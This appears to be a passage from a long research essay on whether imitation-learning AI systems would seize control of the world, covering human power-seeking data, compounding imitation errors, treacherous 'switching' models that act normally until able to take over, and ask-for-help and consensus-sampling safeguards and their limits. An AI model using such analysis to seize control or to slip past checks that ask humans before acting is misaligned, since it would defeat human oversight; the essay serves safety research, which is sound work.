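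In a 2019 online discussion, Cohen proposed a use for imitators that would bring them close to this position. Groups of people would live in a house with a computer and type responses to whatever it showed them, and a system would learn to respond as they did. Cohen asked whether many fast copies of this system could police the world well enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He was confident that seven billion copies would be enough, roughly one to watch each person.

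Some of the copies would manage others. Dai asked whether Cohen was worried that a few of these managers might develop ambitions to take over the world and shape it to their own ideals. Cohen thought this was worth considering but minor compared with the usual fears about AI. He did not think everyone would die if the demonstrators were well-adjusted, however strange things became for the copies. He said the question to ask was whether the real people would try to take over the world when called in to choose the next action.

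That is the right question to ask about an imitator, but choosing well-adjusted people doesn't answer it. Dai had asked about taking over, while Cohen's reply is about everyone dying, and people can want to take over because they have good intentions. And no one could check the demonstrators in advance without giving them a real chance to take over the world.

Cohen also answered that copies with merely human intelligence could be kept in line, because the people running the system could reward and punish them with almost no effort, watch everything they did and decide what they knew. He remarked that a dictator would dream of having such tools. Dai replied that nobody has yet found a very robust way to maintain power over so many copies, and that doing so might corrupt the values of the real people in charge. The question of what people do with power would then apply to the overseers as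 well as to the copies.

Choosing demonstrators carefully should still help. Cohen's scheme labels each household's records so that the operators can pick which household the system imitates, but it is hard to know whom to pick. In the second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, students who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. Gidseg measured personality, attitudes to authority and risk aversion, and found that these did not help predict who would use power well. The players who hardly ever bought power seemed the safest holders of it, since those among them who bought it once always used it to help. An employer could look for demonstrators like them, though declining to spend $2 on power in an experiment is weak evidence that someone would turn down total control.

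Suppose that 5% of candidates would seize total control, and that a test rejects 80% of them along with 20% of everyone else. About 1.3% of those who pass would still seize it. That is a useful reduction, but a group of 10,000 recorded workers who had passed the test would still include about 130 such people. A test with similar error rates could not remove everyone who would seize total control from a large group of workers.

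### What a human ruler might do, compared with an AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), a note he describes as rough, Tom Davidson considers what would happen after a takeover. He first compares the average AI with the average person. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. He therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

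However, Davidson points out that we have to compare the people who would actually seize power, rather than average people, with the AIs that would. Such a person is more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and may be sadistic or vengeful. An AI that seizes power has done so despite training meant to prevent it, which suggests that the attempt to give it good values may have failed too. He thinks this evidence about its values is only moderately strong, because an AI could have learned good values without learning to leave people in charge. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because he expects the AI to make fewer catastrophic mistakes. He also acknowledges that a cruel person might behave better once their power was secure and they had nothing left to gain from mistreating anyone.

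Davidson's case for the decency of AI rests on the rewards that developers add after the imitation stage. A pure imitator has had no such training, so if it seizes control, it probably does so as a copy of the kind of person who would. This selection also weakens the reassurance about extinction, because people who would accept extinction may be more common among those who would seize control. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would accept human extinction, that 10% of people would seize control, and that everyone who would accept extinction is among them. Then 1% of those who took control would accept extinction, ten times the rate among people in general. Cohen and Hutter's second premise has to hold for the people who would take over, and a survey of people in general would make it look safer than it is.

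In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, several commenters thought Davidson judged AI too favourably. Some expected developers to rely much more on training that rewards results, which could produce goals nobody intended. Another thought that AI systems with the same opportunities and incentives as people would behave much as people do. The objection most relevant to imitators was that an AI takeover is more likely than a human one to end in extinction, because almost no competent human has extinction as a goal.

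One commenter replied that Barnett's objection about missing evidence also applies to extinction. Conquerors have needed soldiers, workers and allies, so even Hitler had practical reasons to protect some people. With machines to do everything, the commenter argued, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The commenter who had raised extinction answered, much as Grilo had, that most of what people want involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. The reply was that AI companions might satisfy a dictator just as well.

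The commenter worried about extinction seems to me to have the stronger argument on the narrow point, because we have very good evidence that humans want other people around, while the idea of a ruler content with machines is so far a guess. But a tyrant who keeps people alive because he wants everyone to cower has no reason to free them. The same commenter noted that the survivors of even a terrible regime may one day recover.

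### How wide the estimate has to be

The evidence is consistent with both the optimist's 1% and the pessimist's 50%. Between a quarter and four fifths of students will take a few euros from others when they can do so safely, and at least a third of presidents try to stay in office beyond their terms. Seizing total control would bring a far greater reward but would also be a far greater wrong, and no study shows which would influence people more, so any single figure for the typical person is a guess.

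It is much easier to answer whether at least one person among many would seize total control if they could. Even if θ, the share of people who would, were only one in 10,000, that would be some 800,000 people alive today. An imitator trained on a large and varied population has therefore almost certainly learned from some of them, and its safety depends on how rarely it acts as they would.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Main weakness |
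|---|---|---|
| Leaders dividing money (Bendahan and colleagues, Giurge and colleagues) | 24% to 39% take from others with the least power, 47% to 78% with the most | Tiny stakes, and the experimenters handed out the power |
| Buying power over a partner's pay (Gidseg) | About 84% buy some; 10% repeatedly buy it and only ever do harm | A price limit of $2, and the partner had no say to lose |
| Reasons for wanting power (Lammers and colleagues) | Many want freedom more than influence; no rate for seizing control | Says little about people who feel safe only when nobody can oppose them |
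| Presidents at the end of their term | At least a third try to stay; between 2% and 50% of people in general, depending on selection | Nobody has measured the selection, and a longer term is far from total control |
| Self-coups and voluntary departures | Both happen; no rate | Nobody knows how many leaders had the choice |
| American nuclear monopoly | One state held back; hardly narrows the range | It may not have been capable, and a state is not a person |
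| Dai on extreme situations | Ordinary decency may not last; no rate | A conjecture without measurements |
| Davidson's comparison (Forethought) | People who seize power are probably worse than average; no rate | Informal judgement about rulers nobody has observed |

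## Checking whether the imitation holds in situations no person has faced

An imitator can behave just like a person in one kind of situation but very differently in another. Suppose examiners check 10,000 of the office system's ordinary tasks and find nothing that a worker would not have done. By the rule of three, the system probably does something a worker would not do in fewer than about three in 10,000 tasks of that kind. But if none of the tasks gave it a chance to take control, the check gives no direct evidence of what it would do with one. The examiners could stage such a chance, but they would have no record of a person's behaviour in that situation to compare with the system's.

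Cohen and Hutter's fourth step, that an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well, therefore has to hold in situations where there is no data on human behaviour. Small errors can lead an imitator into unfamiliar situations, where the records of human behaviour may not determine what it does.

### How small errors add up

An imitator's actions change what it sees next, whereas a program that mislabels a photograph still receives the same next one. If the office system pays an invoice that a worker would have questioned, it may soon face an overdrawn account and emails unlike any in the records. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how such errors compound. If an imitator chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations its demonstrator would meet, its expected total error over T actions can be as large as T²ε.

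The first mistake can come at any of T actions, with a chance of at most ε at each. In the worst case, the imitator never recovers and gets every later action wrong too, making up to T mistakes. The average number of mistakes per run is therefore at most T × ε × T. For an error rate of one in a million and 100 actions, this is 0.01, or one wrong action per hundred runs. Only about one run in 10,000 goes wrong at all, but a run that does can contain up to 100 mistakes.

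*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes, and proves that consulting the expert during training does not help in the worst case. Recovery is easier in many real tasks. Ross and Bagnell trained imitators to play a racing game and Mario Bros. by starting with the expert in control and gradually handing over to the imitator. When mistakes can be corrected, such training lowers the limit from T²ε to Tε. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back, but nobody could correct a successful seizure of total control.

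Foster and colleagues found a way to keep the imitator's error from growing with the length of the task, provided the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. They use the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the imitator is trained on *n* complete recordings using the logarithmic error from the invoice example, the distance between its whole runs and the demonstrator's is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n, where N is the number of policies the learner could end up with and δ is the chance that the limit fails. With a million policies, a δ of 1% and 10,000 recordings, the distance is at most about 0.004. Anything the demonstrator would never do then has less than a 1% chance of happening in a run of any length. However, this holds only if the imitator works in the same environment as the one in the recordings.

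Errors can also grow faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) considers continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, where a small error pushes the system slightly off course and the next error pushes it further. Its proof constructs a worst case in which the deviation grows by at least 6% a step until it reaches a cap. At that rate, a deviation would grow more than 300-fold in 100 steps.

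Compounding errors are more likely to leave the accounts in a mess than to produce a takeover, which would require a long series of well-chosen actions. They matter here mainly because they make unprecedented situations more common.

### Why the records cannot settle an unprecedented case

Imagine two models of the office workers. The steady model describes what they do and carries on the same way in every situation. The switching model gives exactly the same probabilities until a particular unprecedented situation arises, and then it takes control. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them once the records are in:

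odds after the records = odds before × (probability of the records under the switching model ÷ probability under the steady model)

The situation never arose in the records, so each recorded action had the same probability under both models. The ratio in brackets is therefore 1, as it was for the absence of a human world ruler. The records leave the odds unchanged, and so would another million hours of ordinary office work.

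The odds between the two models then depend on the odds assigned before seeing the records. Theorists often set these by simplicity, giving a model a weight of 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The switching model can reuse the steady model's program and add instructions for recognising the situation and acting differently in it. If these instructions take Δ extra bits, the switching model has at least 2^−Δ times the steady model's weight, which is about a thousandth for 10 bits and a millionth for 20.

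The table applies this to the 100 invoices from earlier. It adds a model that assigns equal probability to the three actions and starts with a higher weight because its program is 10 bits shorter. All weights are relative to the steady model's.

| Model | Weight before the records | Weight after 100 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 1 |
| Even guessing, 10 bits shorter | about 1,000 | about 1 in 2 trillion |
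| Switching, 20 bits longer | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |

A hundred invoices are enough to all but eliminate the guessing model, but they leave the switching model untouched.

The derivation comes from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, in which Cohen and colleagues prove a more general version. Every model a learner might consider has a twin that behaves identically until some event occurs and then follows a different plan. The twin's share of the weight does not depend on the amount of training data. As data accumulates, the simplest event that has not yet happened does become more complex. To illustrate this, they compare the simplest new event in a person's last month with the simplest in their second month of life. But they also prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving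 cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Being able to take control of the world looks like an event of this kind, because it is absent from the records and seems to need only a short description. Applying the theorem to it is an inference, and nobody has measured how many bits the description would take in a real system. As a crude guide, English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so "when able to take control" would take about 25 bits in a system that already had these concepts. The switching model would then have about one 30-millionth of the steady model's weight. A system without the concepts would need a much longer description.

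If an imitator chooses among the surviving models in proportion to their weights, its chance of seizing control at the first opportunity is roughly the switching model's share. Suppose the company runs 10,000 copies that each get one opportunity and choose independently. At 10 bits, at least one copy would almost certainly take control. At 20 bits, the chance that any copy does is about 1%. The probability is small for a single pure imitator, but training on rewards can increase it.

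Ordinary records do help somewhat. The workers had many small chances to misuse a password or pay a friend's invoice. A model on which people take whatever they can get would have predicted thefts that never happened, so it would have lost nearly all its weight. The only switching models that survive are those in which people switch only when the temptation is larger than any in the records. Unfortunately, those models are not far-fetched. Far more of the student leaders in the Swiss experiments took the selfish option when they had more to gain, and some real workers may be people who would switch but never had the opportunity. For those workers, the switching model would be correct, and an imitator that learned it would be imitating them accurately.

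The calculation describes an ideal learner that keeps and weighs every possible model. Training a neural network produces one set of parameters, and the network may continue the pattern in the records in a way that no list of simple programs would suggest. But the records give the network no examples of unprecedented situations either, so its behaviour in them depends on what its design and training favour.

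### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

If the records cannot settle the matter, the system can ask a person. Cohen built this into the household scheme he proposed in 2019. Before each action, the system would calculate how much it expected to learn from seeing the household choose, using KL divergence to measure how far its beliefs would shift. The household would choose the action if the result was above a set threshold. Otherwise, the system would act alone.

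Suppose the steady model predicts restraint and the switching model predicts seizing control. If the switching model is 10 bits longer, the system expects to learn about 0.011 bits from the household's choice. If it is 20 bits longer, the system expects to learn about 0.00002 bits. With a threshold of 0.001 bits, the system would ask the household in the 10-bit case. In the 20-bit case it would act alone, with about one chance in a million of seizing control.

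Wei Dai noticed another weakness. The system did not update its beliefs after its own actions, so it could base consecutive answers on different models. If someone asked about the weather twice, it might answer first that the weather was fine and then that it was raining. Cohen replied that the system could draw a series of actions from one model, but he conceded that the problem would return each time a person stepped in.

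The imitator that Cohen and colleagues published in 2022 is more cautious. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. It weighs every model of the demonstrator by its initial weight and by how well it predicted the demonstrator's past choices. The system's own actions do not count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
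3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator, who chooses the action.

Suppose it has kept two models, A and B, that disagree about whether the demonstrator would ever seize control.

| | Refrain | Seize | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
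| Model B | 1 | 0 | |
| Imitator | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The system never seizes control on its own, because model B gives that a probability of 0. It asks the demonstrator one time in ten. If model A is right, the demonstrator then seizes control in a tenth of those cases, so the overall chance is 1%, compared with 10% if the demonstrator had been acting throughout. Of the steady and switching models, one gives seizing control a probability of 0 and the other gives refraining a probability of 0, so a system that has kept both will always ask.

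Learning by asking can be slow. Suppose models A and B start with equal weight, α is one in a thousand, and the demonstrator always refrains. Each refusal cuts model A's weight relative to model B's by only 10%, so the system drops model A after 66 refusals. Since the system asks at one in ten opportunities to seize control, it would face about 660 of them before dropping model A.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem. A travel agent tells a restaurant team what each of three fussy clients would like, such as vegetarian dishes or a Michelin star. There are 12 preferences to learn and three possible probabilities for each, giving 531,441 models. A client leaves once it becomes clear that the recommendations do not match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the steps that needed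 a recommendation.

### What the theorems guarantee

If the true model of the demonstrator is among those the system keeps, the minimum rule limits how likely any action is in a single decision. When the demonstrator would take an action with probability *p*, the system takes it without asking with probability at most *p*, because the minimum is taken over a set that includes the true model. Asking the demonstrator adds at most another *p*. The total is therefore at most 2*p*, so an action the demonstrator would never take cannot happen.

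Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the system ever dropping the true model is at most α/w, where *w* is the true model's initial weight. In the travel example α was 10⁻¹⁴, so if all the models started with equal weight, the chance was at most about five in a billion.

They also prove that asking fades. Add up the cube of the probability of asking at every step, for ever. The expected total is at most

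s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. A system that went on asking 1% of the time would eventually exceed any such limit, so the probability of asking has to shrink. But the limit is extremely loose. In the travel example it comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the whole run had only 32,768 steps.

Their main result, Theorem 5, concerns anything that might happen during the first *t* steps, including outcomes that take many actions to bring about. If its probability would have been *p* with the demonstrator acting throughout, then the probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true model stays among those kept, is at most

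t²s / [27 (ln x − ln ln(1 + x))³], where x³ = t²s / (27p).

This limit approaches zero as *p* does, so a catastrophe that is sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge.

"Sufficiently" here means that *p* must be extremely small. In a very easy case with two possible actions, 100 steps, a true model that starts with half of all the weight, and an α of one in a thousand, *p* would need more than 100,000 zeros after the decimal point to bring the limit below 1%. Doubling *p* once for each of the 100 decisions gives a much better limit of about 10³⁰ × *p*, which falls below 1% when *p* is under about 10⁻³². The theorem gives the better limit only over extremely long runs. It is valuable as a proof that safe imitation is possible in a world that never resets, but nobody could use it to certify the office system.

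The results rest on several assumptions:

- The true model of the demonstrator has to be among those the system considers. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many realistic settings, because no program will match a person exactly.
- Someone has to set α well below the true model's initial weight, which they can only estimate.
- For Theorem 5, the world has to respond in the same way whoever chose the action. A bank that trusts a clerk's email but blocks the same email from a machine would break this assumption. So would a demonstrator who answers carelessly because it is only the computer asking.

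### How many questions it would need

Cohen announced the design in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the replies, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano worried about how many questions the system would have to ask. Suppose there are a thousand switching models, and each switches on a different occasion. On each of those occasions, one model's prediction differs from the others, so the system has to ask a question. The answer eliminates only that one model, so eliminating them all would take a thousand questions.

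Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, sketched a method for the simpler case of a demonstrator who never acts at random. If the dangerous models have a combined weight ε (not the error rate above) and the true model has weight δ, the method needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. If the dangerous models have a thousand times the weight of the true one, it needs about a thousand questions, a feasible number for a company. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A model of a person might take a trillion bits to write down, so he would not be surprised if the honest version needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. At a billion questions a second, 2¹⁰⁰ questions would take about 40 trillion years.

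Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter than a treacherous one. A treacherous model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to depart from it, so he thought the predicting part alone should be simpler. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it, much as a compressed file is smaller than the document it unpacks into. If so, a treacherous model could start with more weight than the honest one. It might even be a planner with its own goals, and David Krueger has argued that imitation is especially likely to produce such planners.

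Neither Cohen nor Christiano had a measurement, and Christiano described himself as the more agnostic of the two. His reply convinces me that honesty isn't guaranteed to be simpler, but it doesn't show that treachery is simpler by anything like 100 bits.

### When the demonstrator answers

Every guarantee of this kind is relative to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would seize total control, a system that asks them what to do when it could take control gives them the chance to seize it. Suppose 5% of the office workers would take control if they could, and the system asks one of them at random. The chance of a takeover is then 5%, even though the imitator works exactly as intended.

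Asking could even create a new danger, because someone in the accounts department who would never have found a way into the banks and the power grids would learn from the question that there is one. The company could require several people to agree, or have the system do nothing unless a supervisor approves. Either would probably be safer, but the system would then be following a rule instead of imitating its demonstrator.

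A guarantee relative to a person can still be very useful if that person is trustworthy. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) obtain such a guarantee, without weighing programs, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their system can ask a mentor for help, and it aims to keep the total chance of catastrophe close to the mentor's. They multiply the chances of surviving each step because a high average safety rate can hide a large total risk. A system that is 99.9% safe each day has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 days.

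There is a proof that, in general, any system that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. A second proof shows that the system's rate of asking and its excess risk over the mentor's both fall towards zero, provided that the mentor's possible policies form a class that a system could learn if mistakes were harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to worlds in which actions have permanent effects.

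The 2024 result also assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, the loss of safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. This is reasonable for a doctor treating two similar patients. But a single extra password could turn an ordinary office computer into one that can take over the power grid. If the system's description of its situation places the computer with the password close to the one without it, L has to be enormous and the assumption guarantees very little. The assumption is useful against takeover only if the description places them far apart, so that the system recognises the new situation as new.

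### Attempts to make it practical

The 2022 imitator remains a theoretical design. Cohen and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it is intractable and requires approximation, because no computer could come close to weighing every program that might describe a person. They therefore lacked the tools to test it. Earlier experiments had used related methods that needed less computation, such as training several imitators and deferring to the demonstrator when the imitators disagreed. Cohen and colleagues report that this made the imitators more robust, but all of those experiments took place in environments that restart after a failure.

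An AI could approximate the weighing instead of doing it exactly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, proposes training a system to estimate how probable statements are, in a way that approximates ideal Bayesian reasoning. The system is meant to have no stake in the effects of its predictions, so that it can act as a check on other systems. It might supply the probabilities that the 2022 imitator needs, but it is not an imitator itself.

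*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that is also cautious but does not weigh the models. It takes *k* existing models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it draws an output from one model at random. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all *k*. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the *s* safest models.

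With one round and *s* set to 1, this method is the same as the minimum rule. For models A and B from the table, it would return "refrain" 90% of the time, never return "seize", and return no answer 10% of the time. With two rounds, the chance of no answer falls to 1%.

The method depends mostly on the assumption that enough models are safe. If a company trains ten imitators on the same office records, all ten might fail together, because none of the records covers a situation in which an imitator could take control. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because two models can agree on what to say and still give very different probabilities to the exact wording. If they overlapped by 90% on each word and the overlaps multiplied, the overlap over 100 words would be about 0.003%, and the method would almost always give no answer. Simple yes-or-no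 decisions avoid this problem, but a takeover would probably consist of thousands of keystrokes, few of which would look like a decision to seize power.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, using two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one, and with four rounds it always produced an image. With only 30 prompts, however, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%, and the source that hid the number was easy to catch because it gave all its probability to a single image. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check and leave open how to extend the method to agents that act over many steps.

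## Finding out where the capability would come from

None of the recorded office workers could have taken over the power grid, however much they wanted to. A system that did exactly what they would have done, at their pace and with their knowledge, probably couldn't do it either. If the office system can take over, it must have some advantage that its demonstrators lacked. If it would use this advantage as a person would, it is still an imitation learner, and its safety depends on θ, the share of people who would seize total control if they could. If the advantage comes from some other way of choosing actions, θ is a poor guide to what the system will do.

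### Speed, numbers and tools

Suppose a takeover would require 2,000 hours of reading and typing from a skilled person. A system that works a thousand times as fast could finish the work in two hours. It could still be imitating people, since every keystroke might be one that a person would have made, but its situation would be new. Nobody in the records of human behaviour has lived among people who moved at a thousandth of their pace, so we can't tell from the records how that would affect anyone's choices.

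Large numbers of copies raise the same difficulty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that millions of instances of one AI could exchange information much faster than people can by speaking and writing. It also suggests that an AI might copy itself so that more systems share the goals it wants to survive. The paper concludes that self-replication alone may be enough to take an imitation learner beyond human capabilities. Each copy would still be imitating the worker if it did what the worker would do as one of a million copies.

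The online essay *How dangerous is human-level AI?* lists reasons why no person has taken over the world and discusses which of them would also stop a program of human ability. An ambitious person can die in a car accident, but a program with copies elsewhere survives the deletion of one. A program could also save a backup of itself, try out a change and restore the old version, which a person can't do with their brain. One commenter noted that anyone who builds an army has to stop the soldiers from stealing, defecting or overthrowing their commander. Completely loyal copies would remove that problem.

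Other obstacles would remain. A program that killed everyone would have to keep the power on and replace its own broken hard drives. Rivals of similar ability would also compete for the same opportunities. The essay assumes a system that pursues its goal as efficiently as it can, so it ignores people's wish to let others have a say and their dislike of exhausting effort. A good imitator would still let others have a say. It might also avoid exhausting effort, for example by slowing down in the evening, but its developers would have every reason to remove that habit.

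If the system uses tools, it may imitate people only part of the time. A clerk with a chess program can beat a grandmaster, but the moves come from the program. The office system might use a planning program to find the quickest way to clear the invoices, just as a worker would. The plan might involve taking control of the bank's payment system, which no worker would have thought of. A careful worker would read the plan and refuse to carry it out, and so would a good imitation of that worker, but only if it understood what the plan would do.

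### Doing better than every demonstrator

An imitator can also become more capable than its demonstrators without extra speed or tools. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given question, an exact imitator's score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. But it may beat them all if its operators lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs.

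The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the invoice workers' figures unchanged, at 70% for asking, 25% for forwarding and 5% for paying. At 0.5 they become about 88%, 11% and 0.5%, and near zero the system always asks. Lowering the temperature this far works like a majority vote among the workers, which removes most of their mistakes if they make different ones.

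Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained three small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, without showing them the board or the rules. The models were trained only on players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model almost always choose its most probable move, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above the players they had learned from. The third did not surpass its players, probably because stronger players choose more similar moves, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to remove. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions in which a weak player might blunder. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

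A system at low temperature is no longer strictly an imitation learner, because it underrepresents what a minority of people would do. This could make a takeover less likely. Suppose that 1% of people would seize control, and that nothing in the context shows which person the system is imitating. A temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of a takeover from 1% to about 0.01%. But if 60% of people would seize control, the same setting raises the chance to 69%, and a temperature near zero makes it almost certain. These figures treat a takeover as a single choice, but a language model chooses one word or keystroke at a time, and its earlier steps may already resemble those of someone who would go on to seize control.

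### Knowledge that no one person has

An exact imitator can score higher than each of the people it imitates if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose one worker understands tax and another understands contracts. Each is right 90% of the time on their own subject and 10% on the other, so each scores 50% overall. If each wrote half of the records on each subject, an exact imitator would also score 50%. If each wrote 80% of the records on their own subject, it would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

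Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give a condition that must hold for an imitator to beat two experts, *a* and *b*:

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well an expert does on a question, g is the probability that this expert wrote the answer in the records, and E is the average over the test questions. In the example, the product of the averages of r and g is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for both subjects. The covariance of r and g would be negative if people wrote most about the things they understood least.

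Experiments trained models on short paragraphs by simulated experts, containing both true and false beliefs about fictional people and places. The facts were made up so that the models couldn't have seen them before. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right but made different mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. When each expert knew a different 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mainly about those, a model trained on enough experts came close to a perfect score.

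Combining facts was harder. In one test, each question required two facts, such as who founded a company and where that founder was born, and no single expert knew both. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. More varied wording in the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

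Pooled knowledge seems to me the most likely way for pure imitation to produce a dangerous capability. One worker may know which engineer maintains the link to the bank, while another knows how that engineer stores passwords. A system that learned from both could carry out a series of steps that no one person could have completed, while still imitating in the sense that somebody would have taken each step.

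The system might also pick up the dispositions of the people whose skills it uses. Most of what it knows about breaking into a power grid would come from people who write about doing that, some of whom are criminals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a prompt can lead a system to imitate a very specific type of person, who may not be kind. A prompt that calls for an expert hacker could therefore make a takeover more likely than if the system imitated people in general.

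### Predicting a person and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, has argued that predicting people can demand more ability than being one of them. For example, a web page might list a number followed by its two prime factors, such as 8,633, 89 and 97. The page's author chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a language model predicts text from left to right, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, the author could still multiply them easily, but the model would face the kind of problem that much of the internet's encryption relies on being hard.

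Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists read their results from an instrument, but a model has to predict them from the description of the experiment. A person can make a spelling mistake without trying, but predicting that exact mistake requires knowing the person well. Training a model on human text therefore doesn't inherently limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote the text.

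This ability may not show in what the model writes. If a perfect predictor continues a weak chess player's game, it will play weak moves, because the player would have chosen them. Anyone who judged the predictor by that game would underestimate what it knows about chess.

One reply to Yudkowsky was that even if a task is extremely hard to do perfectly, a system that attempts it need not become very capable. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where you see your opponent's move in advance but in encrypted form, perfect play would require breaking the code. A player who ignores the code and guesses still wins a third of the time, which takes no special skill. A real model also has limited computing power and would gain little by using it to predict random slips.

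Another reply was that developers could test where a model's abilities come from. They could ask it directly how a news story will end, or ask it to predict a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method works better, the model is getting much of its ability from copying human thought, and that ability is less likely to go far beyond ours. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, the model improved from 34% to over 60% when it wrote out a step, which is a small piece of evidence for this.

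Still, a prompt can bring out some of the hidden ability. Many texts give the outcome before the events. For example, if a model has learned from chess games that begin with the result, an operator can ask for the moves of a game that White wins. The most likely moves are then better than an ordinary player's. This technique becomes risky when the operator asks for something that no person has achieved.

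### When the likeliest author is an AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the process by which people write text, post it online and collect it for training. Given a prompt, which supplies part of the picture, the model estimates what sort of world would have produced that part and then predicts the rest.

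Suppose an operator asks for a scientific paper far better than any human could write. Suppose also that AIs write 1% of papers in the field, that a human paper is this good one time in a million, and that an AI's paper is this good one time in a hundred. The odds that the author is an AI are then

(0.01 × 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 101 to 1.

The model should therefore assign a probability of about 99% to the author being an AI, and predict what an AI would write. For an ordinary paper, which humans and AIs are equally likely to produce, that probability would still be 1%. The request for superhuman work has changed whom the model imitates, and the operator might never notice.

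The office system could have a similar problem even if nobody asks it for genius-level work. If its records show that "the worker" has just reconciled 10,000 accounts in a minute, a human is no longer the most likely source of the next keystroke. Adding a note that a careful human is at the keyboard may not help because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a prompt can only supply observations, and labels can be false.

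Human restraint then offers little reassurance, because the system is no longer imitating a human. Hubinger and colleagues would expect a pure predictor never to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it were predicting an agent that would. Cohen and Hutter's reply about AI characters in stories is that human authors don't know how to take over the world. That reply is weaker here, because the predicted author is supposed to be a real AI whose work succeeds. The model's own abilities would still limit it, so if it predicted a brilliant AI badly, the plan it wrote would be bad too.

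Despite this danger, Hubinger and colleagues consider careful prompting the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models. An operator could describe a human researcher starting a project and ask for the result of a year's work. The model would then be predicting the outcome of a long human process instead of a feat no human could achieve. The method works only as long as a human remains the most likely author of the requested work, which becomes harder to ensure as that work gets better and as AIs write more of the web.

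### Whether pure imitation could get that far

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares Barnett's doubt that imitators would become very powerful, but gives a more specific reason. In a 2025 response to a plan for safe AI that relied on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, he objected that people keep learning for years, while a model that imitates them stops changing when its training ends.

Byrnes illustrated this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In his example, someone stops AlphaZero at grandmaster level, a rating of 2500, and trains an imitator on every stage of its progress from beginner to that point. Byrnes was sure that the imitator could not continue improving to 3500, far beyond any human, without further training. His opponent at first agreed, but later said that a future imitator might do so if it could also play practice games.

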